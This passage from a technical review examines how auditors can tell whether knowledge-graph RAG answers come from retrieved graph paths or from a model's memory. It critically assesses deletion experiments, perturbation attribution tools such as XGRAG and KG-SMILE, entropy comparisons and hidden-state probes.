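One of their cases shows that deletion can reveal a path's influence even when the model almost certainly knows the fact. They asked which country Justin Bieber was born in after deleting the triple that gives his nationality as Canadian. Reasoning on Graphs then answered "London", meaning the city in Ontario, and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". The graph still contained a route from Bieber's birthplace to Canada, but neither system used it to reach the right answer. Neither answered from the model's memory either, perhaps because the remaining facts in the prompt pointed to a city and a province.

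### Memory or another route through the graph?

If an answer stays correct after its path is removed, the system can produce the answer without that path. The path could still have contributed to the original run if the answer had more than one sufficient source. In the new run, the model may have remembered the answer, or the system may have found another route to it in the graph. If it found another route, an editor may still be able to change the answer by correcting the triples on that route.

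Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, tested the second explanation by making sure another route remained. They used software to find rules in the graph, such as "if someone's parent has another son, that son is their brother". They then deleted triples that followed from a rule and kept the triples needed to infer them. For example, the graph might no longer state that Jaxon Bieber is Justin's brother, but it would still show that both are sons of Jeremy Bieber. In the main experiments, they replaced entity names with random numbers so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

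Most systems had difficulty finding the remaining route. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of questions for which a system's output included the answer whose triple they had deleted, counting only questions for which the system gave at least one correct answer. This share fell for all six systems in the main comparison. For a seventh, Generate-on-Graph, it fell from 96% to 28% on a graph of family relationships and from 57% to 23% on part of Freebase.

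The routes themselves were usually good enough. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the remaining route and the rule, it found the deleted answer in 90% to 94% of cases. About 70% of the systems' failures occurred because they never retrieved a suitable route. (Some of the other failures may have been reasonable, since a rule could qualify if it held in as few as 30% of the cases where it applied. One example infers that a phone belongs to a product series because its successor does.)

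These results suggest that memory is the more likely explanation when one of these systems gives the same answer after a deletion. Scores also rose when the researchers restored the entities' names, which they take as a sign that the models rely heavily on memory. But names also make it easier to match a question to the right part of a graph, so either could explain the improvement.

Systems that search more flexibly sometimes find another route when triples are deleted. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, studied Plan-on-Graph, in which a model explores a graph and corrects its own search. As they deleted more of the triples needed for each question, the chains behind its answers grew longer because it was taking detours, and fewer answers had any retrieved chain behind them because it was answering other questions from memory.

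The effect of deleting evidence also depends on the size of the graph. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 systems a small graph of supporting triples for each of 1,050 questions and deleted about 30% of it. Deleting the triples nearest the answer lowered F1 scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points, compared with 1.9 to 12.1 points for random deletion. For the four language models that simply read the triples, deleting those nearest the answer lowered F1 by 14.2 points more than random deletion in small graphs and 4.5 points more in large ones.

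This fits the idea that large graphs offer more alternative routes. But a large graph may also just contain more mentions of the answer, and a model can pick a likely name without following any route to it. Wang and colleagues caution that a fall in the score doesn't show what caused it. Some deletions even helped. NSM, an older system, improved by 24 points when it lost triples around the entity in the question, presumably because they had been distracting it. If an answer changes after a deletion, the deleted triples affected it, but they may have been a distraction rather than a reason for the answer.

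Current models can often answer the standard benchmark questions from memory alone. El Khatib and Difallah compared the accuracy of two recent models without a graph with their accuracy in Think-on-Graph. Their damaged graph was missing 40% of the triples needed to answer the questions.

| Model and benchmark | No graph | Think-on-Graph, complete graph | Think-on-Graph, damaged graph |
|---|---|---|---|
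| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1% | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7% | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5, ComplexWebQuestions | 74.0% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ComplexWebQuestions | 62.8% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

On WebQSP, the complete graph added only five to seven points, and the damaged graph was no better than no graph. When a model can answer about four in five questions without a graph, a correct answer after a deletion is very little evidence about the path's role. ComplexWebQuestions is a better test for Claude Opus 4.8 because the graph made more difference there.

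An auditor can try to reduce a model's reliance on memory by instructing it to use only the supplied facts. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* tested this with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about Wikidata. Each prompt normally contained 50 triples. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answers.

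| Instruction | Correct triples | Triples about something unrelated | No triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the triples and your own knowledge | 0.627 | 0.231 | 0.299 |
| Use only the triples | 0.579 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

With the stricter prompt, the models almost never answered correctly from memory. That prompt also required a fixed answer format, which affects scoring, so the scores for correct triples aren't comparable between the two rows.

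In the same experiments, *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* also tested whether the triples around the path matter. Keeping the path in the prompt but replacing about half of all the triples with unrelated ones changed the score by only 0.003. This suggests that the surrounding context does not play a large role, at least when a model answers from a fixed list. The result is weaker evidence about agents, which may need the surrounding graph to find the path.

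To check whether an answer came from the model's memory, an auditor could delete the path from the saved prompt and ask for the answer twice, once with the strict instruction and once with the instruction that lets the model use its own knowledge. If the model still answered "Lebanese" only when it was free to use its own knowledge, memory would be the likely source. If it gave that answer under both instructions, the auditor should look for another triple that suggests the nationality, such as Alaouié's birthplace. The test isn't fully reliable, since GPT-4.1-nano was given a similar strict instruction in Dell'Oro's experiments and still sometimes gave the true answer instead of the one in the graph.

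## Methods that score graph elements by perturbing them

Terrenzi and colleagues deleted the entities an agent had cited and averaged the results over 25 questions. Other researchers have built tools that apply the same idea to a single answer and score each node or edge by its influence. *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) says its tool produces "causally grounded explanations".

These tools run experiments on the model, so they offer more than a displayed path does. But the scores also depend on how the software processes the results. The developers have mostly checked the scores against what looks relevant to the answer, which may not be what influenced it.

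### Answer, remove, answer again

The graph tools follow a procedure that Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-Ex*, applied to ordinary text:

1. The system answers the question from all the retrieved material.
2. The software removes one element, such as a word, a node or an edge.
3. The model answers again.
4. The software measures how much the answer changed and scores the removed element accordingly.
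5. The software restores the element and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next one.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025) call such explanations approximate and warn that they don't necessarily show how the model works. The developers of the graph tools make stronger claims. The tools differ mainly in what they remove and how they compute the score.

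*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether removing part of a graph path changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Its graph contains about 53,000 medical entities and was built from a collection of articles. For each question, the system finds the shortest path between the entities in the question, turns it into a short paragraph, and uses that paragraph to guide a search of the articles. The tool removes a node, an edge or a whole triple from the path before this search, so a changed answer may mean that the removed element mattered to the model, or that its absence led the search to different articles.

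KG-SMILE removes random groups of triples. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, do this 20 times per question and compare each new answer with the original. They then fit a linear model, called a surrogate because it stands in for the real system. In simplified form, it is

$$S_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij},$$

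where $S_i$ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer in run $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ kept triple $j$ and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the triple's score. The fit also weights the runs by how closely each reduced graph resembles the full one. As printed, the formula gives the most weight to the graphs that resemble it least, which is the opposite of the usual practice and may be a misprint.

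XGRAG first merges entities of the same type whose names are similar enough, such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson", and then removes single nodes or edges from the retrieved subgraph. Merging is a sensible way to handle repeated facts, but it can also combine entities that are actually distinct. For example, two films called *Kafr Kasem* would become one node.

XGRAG also changes the system it explains. It runs on LightRAG, a cheaper alternative to Microsoft GraphRAG that normally gives the model both graph data and passages of text. Li and colleagues withhold the passages and use a stricter prompt to make the effect of a removal easier to see. But without the passages, XGRAG's scores can't show whether the deployed system takes its answer from one.

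### How a tiny effect gets the top score

XGRAG computes a node's importance by comparing the original answer $a_0$ with the answer $a_p$ that the model gives after losing element $p$. It then divides by the highest score for that question:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(p) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(a_0, a_p), \qquad \mathrm{Imp}_{\mathrm{norm}}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p'} \mathrm{Imp}(p')}.$$

Suppose removing the director changes the answer substantially and gives a raw score of 0.60, while removing the country of production gives 0.30. Dividing by the highest score turns these into 1 and 0.5. Now suppose the model answers from memory, and the same removals only slightly change its wording. The raw scores are 0.02 and 0.01, but they also become 1 and 0.5. A user would see the same "most influential" node in both cases, although the graph hardly mattered in the second.

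XGRAG labels an element important if its normalized score is above 0.5. It therefore always finds at least one important element unless no removal changes the answer at all, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. Showing the raw scores as well would solve most of this problem.

Even the raw scores need care, because they are based on comparing the meanings of whole texts. The software might rate "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" as fairly similar because both are nationalities, and find some difference between "Lebanese" and "He comes from Lebanon". For a factual question, an auditor should also check whether the fact in the answer changed.

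### What the tools found

Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on questions about stories and encyclopedia articles, using models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They compared XGRAG's node removal with RAG-Ex's word removal, and its edge removal with RAG-Ex's sentence removal. In the table, F1 measures how well the elements each method rates as important match a reference set. Reciprocal rank is higher when a method puts the most relevant element nearer the top. The last three columns show how much the top 10%, 30% and 50% of the method's ranking overlap with the same portions of the reference ranking.

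| Method | F1 | Reciprocal rank | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex, words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| XGRAG, nodes | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| RAG-Ex, sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| XGRAG, edges | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The advertised 14.81% improvement is a relative increase in F1, from 0.54 to 0.62. Li and colleagues also write that XGRAG outperforms the baseline "across all metrics at both levels", but in their own results edge removal did worse than sentence removal on the top 10% and top 50%, and tied on the top 30%.

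Several of the supporting experiments used only the story of Goldilocks. On that story, F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 depending on the language model, a wide range for a method described as robust across models. When duplicates were not merged, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

Li and colleagues also report that importance scores often correlate strongly with how well connected a node is, but they counted only statistically significant correlations. In a graph of 21 nodes, the size of their worked example, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 to be significant, so their count leaves out weaker ones. The method itself also probably produces some correlation, because removing a well-connected node removes more edges.

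Balanos and colleagues found that removing a whole triple changed the answer more often than the other kinds of removal for 57 of 128 questions from medical entrance exams and 23 of 37 from a broader benchmark. One would expect this, because removing a triple removes more material. They also found that diseases were among the most influential kinds of node, but they were by far the largest group in the graph, at 31% of all entities.

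They also found that the most influential edges tended to be either the most or the least central on their path. They ranked the edges on each path by centrality, from 0 to 1. When a path has only two edges, one is ranked 0 and the other 1, so neither can fall in the middle. The pattern may therefore come largely from short paths.

Their worked example shows that a single score can mislead. An exam question describes a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because missing kidneys left too little amniotic fluid, and asks whether this is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The right answer is a sequence (Potter sequence), but the system chose "an association". The path linked underdeveloped lungs to high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs, and that condition to low amniotic fluid, but neither triple helps to choose between the options.

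When the tool removed the blood-pressure node, the answer changed to "a sequence". It also changed when the tool removed only the relation from the second triple, but stayed the same when the tool removed that whole triple. One possible reason is that the first two removals left broken text, such as "is risk factor for" with nothing after it, while the third left a complete statement. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even small edits can give a model unfamiliar input and confound this kind of measurement.

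The system answered the question incorrectly with the blood-pressure node and correctly without it, but the tool presented that condition to the user as "the most important condition for answering the question".

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested KG-SMILE on ten questions, using GPT-3.5-turbo and a graph of diabetes-related facts. They marked the nodes that an explanation should highlight and measured how well KG-SMILE's scores separated these from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.878 at temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most probable next token, and 0.744 at temperature 1, where it picks more randomly. Two questions scored 0.50 even at temperature 0, and one of them fell to 0.10 at temperature 1.

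### Relevance used as a yardstick for influence

XGRAG's results depend on how Li and colleagues define "ground truth". They count a graph element as truly important if its similarity to the model's answer is above 0.5, which is meant to approximate human intuition about relevance. This measures plausibility, because an element can resemble the answer whether or not the model used it.

If the model answers "Lebanese" from memory, removing the node "Lebanese" changes nothing, and a good method should give the node a score of zero. But the node matches the answer exactly, so that zero would be a mistake under the ground truth. If the model does follow the path, it needs the triple that links the film to its director. This triple contains nothing that resembles "Lebanese", so the ground truth might leave it out, and a method that correctly scores it as important could lose points.

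Similarity to the answer is a reasonable measure of relevance, which can be assessed without knowing what the model did with the triples. *SmoGVLM* (2026) uses it to check whether a system retrieves triples related to the correct answer.

An example in the XGRAG paper shows the problem. Asked what material Della's gift for Jim is made of in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", the system answered "Gold watch". The gift is actually a platinum chain for a watch Jim already owns. XGRAG ranked "Della" first and "Gold Watch" second, which may well be a good account of how the error arose. But Li and colleagues present the answer as correct and say that removing "Gold Watch" led to an incorrect one. Their ground truth can't reveal the error because it uses the model's own answer as the reference.

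They acknowledge that relying on similarity "may introduce inherent biases", and suggest using language models as judges or having people rate the relevance of each element. These methods might measure relevance better, but they would not measure influence. RAG-Ex had already been compared with human judgments. Users marked the parts of a prompt they believed were significant, and RAG-Ex's choices matched theirs with an F1 of 76.9%. Sudhi and colleagues call this property intuitiveness, which is a more accurate name for it.

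KG-SMILE's other measures have similar problems:

- **Fidelity.** Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues describe this as how close the new answers are to the original, but the figures appear to show how well the linear model fits the 20 runs. The fit is perfect, with average errors of around $10^{-16}$, the size of a computer's rounding errors. A linear model with as many coefficients as data points can nearly always achieve this, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. A better test would be whether the model predicts the effects of removals that it wasn't fitted to.
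- **Faithfulness.** They define this as the correlation between the quality of the explanations and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on benchmarks. The text gives correlations of 0.933 and 0.070 for temperatures 0 and 1, while the table gives 0.976 and 0.846. Whichever figures are right, a correlation could simply mean that some questions are easier both to answer and to explain.
- **Stability.** They add one triple to the graph and check whether the explanation highlights the same nodes. At temperature 0, the overlap was perfect in nine of ten cases. In the tenth it was only 0.10, but there the added triple supplied a new answer to the question. If the model used that triple, the explanation should have changed. A method that always highlighted the same nodes would score perfectly.

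### Testing against known causes

To test whether a scoring method identifies what caused an answer, researchers need answers whose causes they already know. They could invent a film and a director, state the director's nationality in a single triple, and confirm that the model can't answer without it. If replacing the nationality in the triple then changes the answer to match, a good method should rank that triple near the top.

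The test also needs cases in which the graph had no influence on the answer. Researchers could ask a question that the model reliably answers correctly without the graph, and supply only unrelated triples, including one about another Lebanese director. If replacing all of these triples with other unrelated ones never changed the answer, every score should be close to zero. XGRAG's normalized scores would probably fail this test, because any small change in the answer's wording would produce a top-ranked node.

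*COFFEQA* (2026) describes a way to make planted facts plausible. A language model replaces the answer with another of the same type, such as one person with another, and edits the surrounding passage to match. *COFFEQA* does this to create training data, but auditors could use the same procedure. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives researchers more control by training models on an artificial knowledge graph, so they know which facts each model could have learned.

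### Random variation

An answer may change for reasons unrelated to the removed node. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make answers repeatable, but that doesn't guarantee identical output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated the same prompts at temperature 0 and found that the number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Li and colleagues also used. Most of the differences in wording were small, but a small difference is enough to give a node the top score when every real effect is close to zero.

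Testing many elements makes false alarms more likely. If an unchanged prompt gave a different answer 5% of the time, removing 21 irrelevant nodes one by one would produce at least one change in about two-thirds of cases ($1 - 0.95^{21} \approx 0.66$). The risk is probably highest when the model gives several answers similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation between runs of an unchanged prompt hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but is significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

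Repeating each run would show how much answers vary by chance, but a model can also react to harmless changes in its prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the effect of a targeted change with the effect of one that shouldn't matter. As a control, an auditor could reorder the graph's triples or reword a relation. XGRAG can already replace an entity's name with a synonym, which would also be a suitable control, but Li and colleagues use it as another way to find important nodes.

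### Facts that work together

Overdetermination can also occur within the graph. If Alaouié's nationality and his birthplace would each be enough for the model to answer "Lebanese", a method that removes elements one at a time scores both at zero.

KG-SMILE removes groups of facts, so some runs may remove both. But its linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a case where either fact alone is enough. The table compares this case with one where the answer requires both facts. An unchanged answer scores 1 and a changed one scores 0, and the four combinations of keeping or removing each fact have equal weight.

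| How the facts work | Scores from removing one at a time | Scores from a linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| The model needs both | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Removing one fact at a time misses both facts in the first case. The linear surrogate detects them but, like the Shapley value, gives the same scores in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an auditor has to look at the results for each combination.

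Testing every combination of facts quickly becomes impractical as the graph grows, since 21 nodes have about two million of them. *Explaining Fine Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals A Knowledge Graph Driven Framework* (2025) instead searches for a small set of graph changes that together shift a model's output. The method was designed for fine-tuned models rather than GraphRAG, but a similar search could find pairs of facts that removing one fact at a time would miss.

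### What an explanation costs

XGRAG needs at least one extra model call for each element it tests. Scoring the nodes in the example about Della's gift takes 21 calls, and scoring the edges takes another 15. Li and colleagues estimate that retrieval on LightRAG needs one call and about 100 tokens per run, compared with some 610,000 tokens on Microsoft GraphRAG. These figures don't include reading the subgraph and writing an answer, which the model also has to do on every run.

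KGRAG-Ex needs fewer model calls than RAG-Ex because a path has fewer parts than a page of text. It averaged about 20 calls per question, while RAG-Ex needed 61 to 65 when removing five tokens at a time. KG-SMILE's 20 runs took between 17 and 27 seconds in total.

A careful audit that ran each removal five times, along with five runs of a harmless change, would need ten times as many calls. An operator could do this for a disputed medical answer but probably not for every answer. Deleting the whole displayed path at once and repeating that a few times would take fewer calls, but would show only whether the path mattered.

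### Telling the model that its evidence was poor

*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the language of causal intervention, but its method, Ca2KG, varies the prompt and keeps the retrieved paths fixed. It asks the model the same question three times. The first prompt is ordinary. The second tells the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved material was poor, and the third tells it to assume that it used the material improperly.

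If the answer changes, the instruction may have caused the change, so the change doesn't show what any path contributed. In one of their examples, the model was asked for the capital of Argentina. It first answered "argentina", and then "buenos aires" under both other prompts. The model almost certainly knows this fact from training, so it could have corrected itself without using the graph.

Ca2KG is meant to produce more reliable confidence estimates. The model receives its three answers and assigns each one a probability under each prompt. The method then scores an answer $a$ by its average probability, reduced if the probability varies between prompts:

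$$\mathrm{CCI}(a) = \overline{\mathrm{CE}}(a)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{var}}(a)\big).$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the average probability and $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{var}}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest. But the model is instructed to give an answer the same probability under all three prompts, equal to the share of the three answers that agree. An answer given twice therefore gets 0.67 each time, so the variation is zero and the score is the fraction of the three prompts that produced that answer. In the Argentina example, the model gave "Buenos Aires" probabilities of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.80, so the variation arose only because it didn't follow the instructions.

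With GPT-3.5 on the simpler WebQSP questions, the whole system raised accuracy to 76.9%, from 34.0% for a basic GraphRAG system, and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.646 to 0.196. But without the two prompts that tell the model it was wrong, accuracy was still 75.2% and the gap was 0.245, so most of the improvement didn't depend on those prompts.

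## Evidence from model probabilities and internal states

Perturbation tools change a model's input and compare the answers. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its next-token probabilities and internal activity as it wrote the original answer. If these differ between answers from memory and answers taken from the prompt, an auditor could classify the original answer directly, instead of inferring its source from how the model responds after part of the input is deleted.

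Most of this research uses text passages rather than graph paths. The detectors built for graphs predict whether an answer is wrong, not where it came from.

### Finding the true source of a claim

Testing such a method requires answers whose sources researchers already know. To create them, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a number, often a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original.

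For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, it dated the film to 1977 but cited three of the passages that had been edited to say 1952. When asked about the first iPhone, the model followed the edited passages and wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967.

The tests covered five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with 800 questions for each model. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama, and was 13.3% for the largest Qwen model (14 billion parameters). Among the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no help in telling which of the two a claim came from.

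The rates depend heavily on how the researchers edited the passages. In an earlier version of the test, they left the titles unchanged, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. An auditor who edits a knowledge graph could make the same mistake by changing a triple but not the entity's description.

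The rate also depends on the size of the change. Moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6% for the same model, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring how strongly a model resists implausible evidence. Strictly speaking, the labels also describe the second run, not the original one.

The largest Qwen model often answered from the passages but included an objection, as it did in 140 cases. Asked when *Jersey Shore* last aired, for example, it gave the false year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the context, which is reasonable because the model did give the false value. Three human annotators often disagreed, but their majority verdict matched the automatic labels 83% of the time.

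### Comparing probabilities with and without the evidence

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether a method could recover these labels without editing the passages and generating a new answer. Their own method looks at the token that carries the disputed number and measures how much the retrieved material changes the model's uncertainty there. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. For a question $q$, retrieved evidence $E$ and preceding words $y_{<t}$, the change is

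$$\Delta H_t = H\big(p(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid q, E, y_{<t})\big).$$

Suppose a model gives "1977" a probability of 0.97 with the passages and 0.95 without them. The entropy hardly changes, which suggests that the model had already learned the year in training. If the probability without the passages is instead spread over dozens of years, adding the passages lowers the entropy sharply, which suggests that the answer came from them.

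Abbas and colleagues compare methods using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC across six models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy at the disputed token | Effect of all the passages on one token | 0.697–0.877 | 0.788 |
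| ConSens | Effect of all the passages on a whole sentence | 0.619–0.751 | 0.699 |
| Leave-one-out | Fall in the claim's likelihood after deleting one passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.613 |
| ContextCite | Influence estimated from 64 random deletions | 0.507 (Qwen2.5-7B only) | – |
| Entailment check | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.452–0.553 | 0.514 |

The top of each range except ConSens's comes from the smallest model, which had only six claims from memory, so it is less reliable than it looks. Even so, the deletion methods clearly do badly. On Qwen2.5-7B, leave-one-out scored 0.541 and ContextCite scored 0.507, with an uncertainty range of 0.413 to 0.605 for ContextCite. Deleting one passage changes little if another passage or the model's memory can supply the same fact, as with overdetermined answers in general. Neither method was designed to separate memory from context, though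 users might wrongly expect them to.

Abbas and colleagues say the entailment check fails because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because they had edited the passages to contradict the claims from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim. A careful human reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the experiment mainly shows that the checking software failed to detect changed numbers.

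In their tests, probabilities computed with the passages in the prompt carried almost no information about the source. For five of the six models, these signals were indistinguishable from guessing. Logging only the probability of "Lebanese" when the system answers would therefore not be enough. The auditor would also need its probability without the retrieved triples.

### Knowing a fact and using it

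Even the comparison with and without evidence doesn't directly measure what the model used. Abbas and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-7B's claims according to whether the model could produce the same value without any passages. In the replacement test, 29 of the 220 claims it could produce this way came from memory, compared with 6 of the 205 it couldn't. An answer from memory was more likely when the model could produce the value without passages, but it still followed the edited passages for the other 191 of those claims.

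The method's AUROC was 0.812 for values the model hadn't learned in training and 0.651 for those it had. It therefore performs worse on learned facts, which are the hardest to audit. If the model has learned that Alaouié is Lebanese, adding the two triples will barely change its probabilities, whether it copies the nationality from them or relies on its training.

The method also gives too many false alarms to be useful in practice. Claims from memory are rare, so even a fairly good ranking puts many claims from the context near the top. At best, 45% of the flagged claims came from memory. In the main comparison, the researchers also specified which number to examine. When the method had to select from all the numbers in an answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

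### Where deletion scores go wrong

Trinh and colleagues controlled what their models knew by fine-tuning them on one set of documents and holding back another. They wrote prompts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, and each prompt included three passages from the training documents and three from the held-back ones. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, scored the passages. The researchers converted these scores into guesses about whether each passage contributed through the prompt or through the weights.

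The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the results of Abbas and colleagues, but the test's labels show which passages were in the training documents, not which source the model used when it answered. If a model copied a fact from a passage that it had also memorized, the label would be "weights", and the test would mark a method wrong for correctly detecting the copying.

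Trinh and colleagues' comparison of rankings is more convincing. They ranked the same passages by importance for the same question before and after fine-tuning. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some methods barely did better than chance. Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a fault, but the changed rankings could be accurate if fine-tuning changed what the model relied on. In either case, an auditor shouldn't reuse importance scores after the model has changed.

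Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, give a breakdown of the cases in which leave-one-out fails. They study classifiers built from language models, which choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Their method, Jevidence, learns to predict leave-one-out scores from the model's attention. They compared the two methods on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant parts of a document, and sorted the questions into four groups:

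- Deleting one marked part lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
- No single deletion did this, but deleting all the marked parts together did.
- Deleting all the marked parts made little difference, because unmarked parts also contained the evidence.
- The model essentially didn't need the document.

In the first group, leave-one-out ranked a marked part first almost as often as Jevidence did, trailing by 1.2 percentage points on one model and 4.6 on another. In the other three groups, it trailed by 20 to 30 points on the first model and 34 to 42 on the second.

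Jevidence is therefore much better at finding relevant evidence, which is what Cheng and colleagues designed it to do. But an auditor may want the opposite result in the last group, because a method that measures necessity should give every part a low score if the model didn't need the document. Jevidence can also find the right evidence when the answer is wrong. On one model, it ranked a marked part first for 78% of the questions that the model got wrong. A display built this way could therefore show the right triples beside an answer unrelated to them.

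### A probe that separates memory from context

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from these numbers. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained one to tell whether an answer comes from the model's memory or from the prompt.

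The training examples came from Wikipedia, and each gave the model only one source for the answer, either its memory or the passage. The researchers first checked whether the model could name an entity without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence with the name from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage for the model to read. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

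A linear probe applied at the first token of the model's answer reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92 on new examples. A classifier given only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the two kinds of example differ somewhat in their language, but not enough to explain the probe's result. The probe's training also avoids contradictions between the model's memory and the prompt, which is an advantage if models process those cases differently.

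Brink and colleagues then applied the probe to questions that the models could answer from memory, after adding to each prompt a paragraph that contained the answer. This case matters most for the Kafr Kasem path. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. If these attributions are correct, models usually take an answer from the prompt even when they could give it from memory.

This is some of the most direct evidence available on overdetermined answers, because the researchers didn't delete or falsify anything. However, the 87.1% is based only on the probe's classifications. Nobody has independent labels for the source of these answers, and none of the probe's training examples had two sources available at once.

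There is also reason to think the figure is too high. When Brink and colleagues paired questions the models could answer with unrelated paragraphs, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the unrelated paragraph contained the answer's words, the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was only 72%. The presence of those words seems to make the probe more likely to label an answer "context", although the model may sometimes have copied them. In the test with two sources, the answer's words were always in the paragraph.

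The probe was less accurate on statements made from Wikidata triples that contradict what the model knows, which were the material most similar to a knowledge graph. Its F1 scores on these ranged from 0.77 to 0.81. For Mistral-7B, it scored 0.84 on geographical relations but only 0.37 on corporate ones, such as which company owns a product. Brink and colleagues attribute the low score to a lack of such facts in the training data. A developer building a probe for a graph system would have to train it on the kinds of relation in that graph, and train another for each new model.

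### What 87.1% would mean for a path

If the result carried over to graph prompts, there would be a good chance that a displayed path containing the answer had contributed to it. But the "context" label covers anything in the prompt, so for the Kafr Kasem question, the probe could correctly report "context" when the model had inferred "Lebanese" from the birthplace triple, which wasn't displayed. The probe also gives only a single label, so it couldn't describe a model that took the director's name from the path and his nationality from memory.

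The figure casts some doubt on the idea that models mostly answer from memory. The experiments on graphs don't establish that idea either. GPT-5.5 answered 79% of WebQSP questions without a graph, and many answers stayed the same after the evidence was deleted, but these results don't show how a model answers when it has the evidence.

The results of Abbas and colleagues agree with the probe's. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages for 191 (87%) of the 220 values it could produce without passages. The near match with 87.1% is a coincidence, since one experiment used passages that contradicted the model's memory and the other used passages that agreed with it. Still, both suggest that memory often acts as a backup, like Billy's rock.

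This remains uncertain for the models people now use most. The probe covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often when the passages contradicted it, and frontier models store far more facts. Abbas and colleagues couldn't apply their method to closed models, which don't expose the probabilities it needs.

### Measuring attention to a graph path

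Some researchers have looked for graph-specific signs in a model's attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token the model processes, a head assigns weights to that token and those before it. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. The total weight on the path seems a natural thing to measure.

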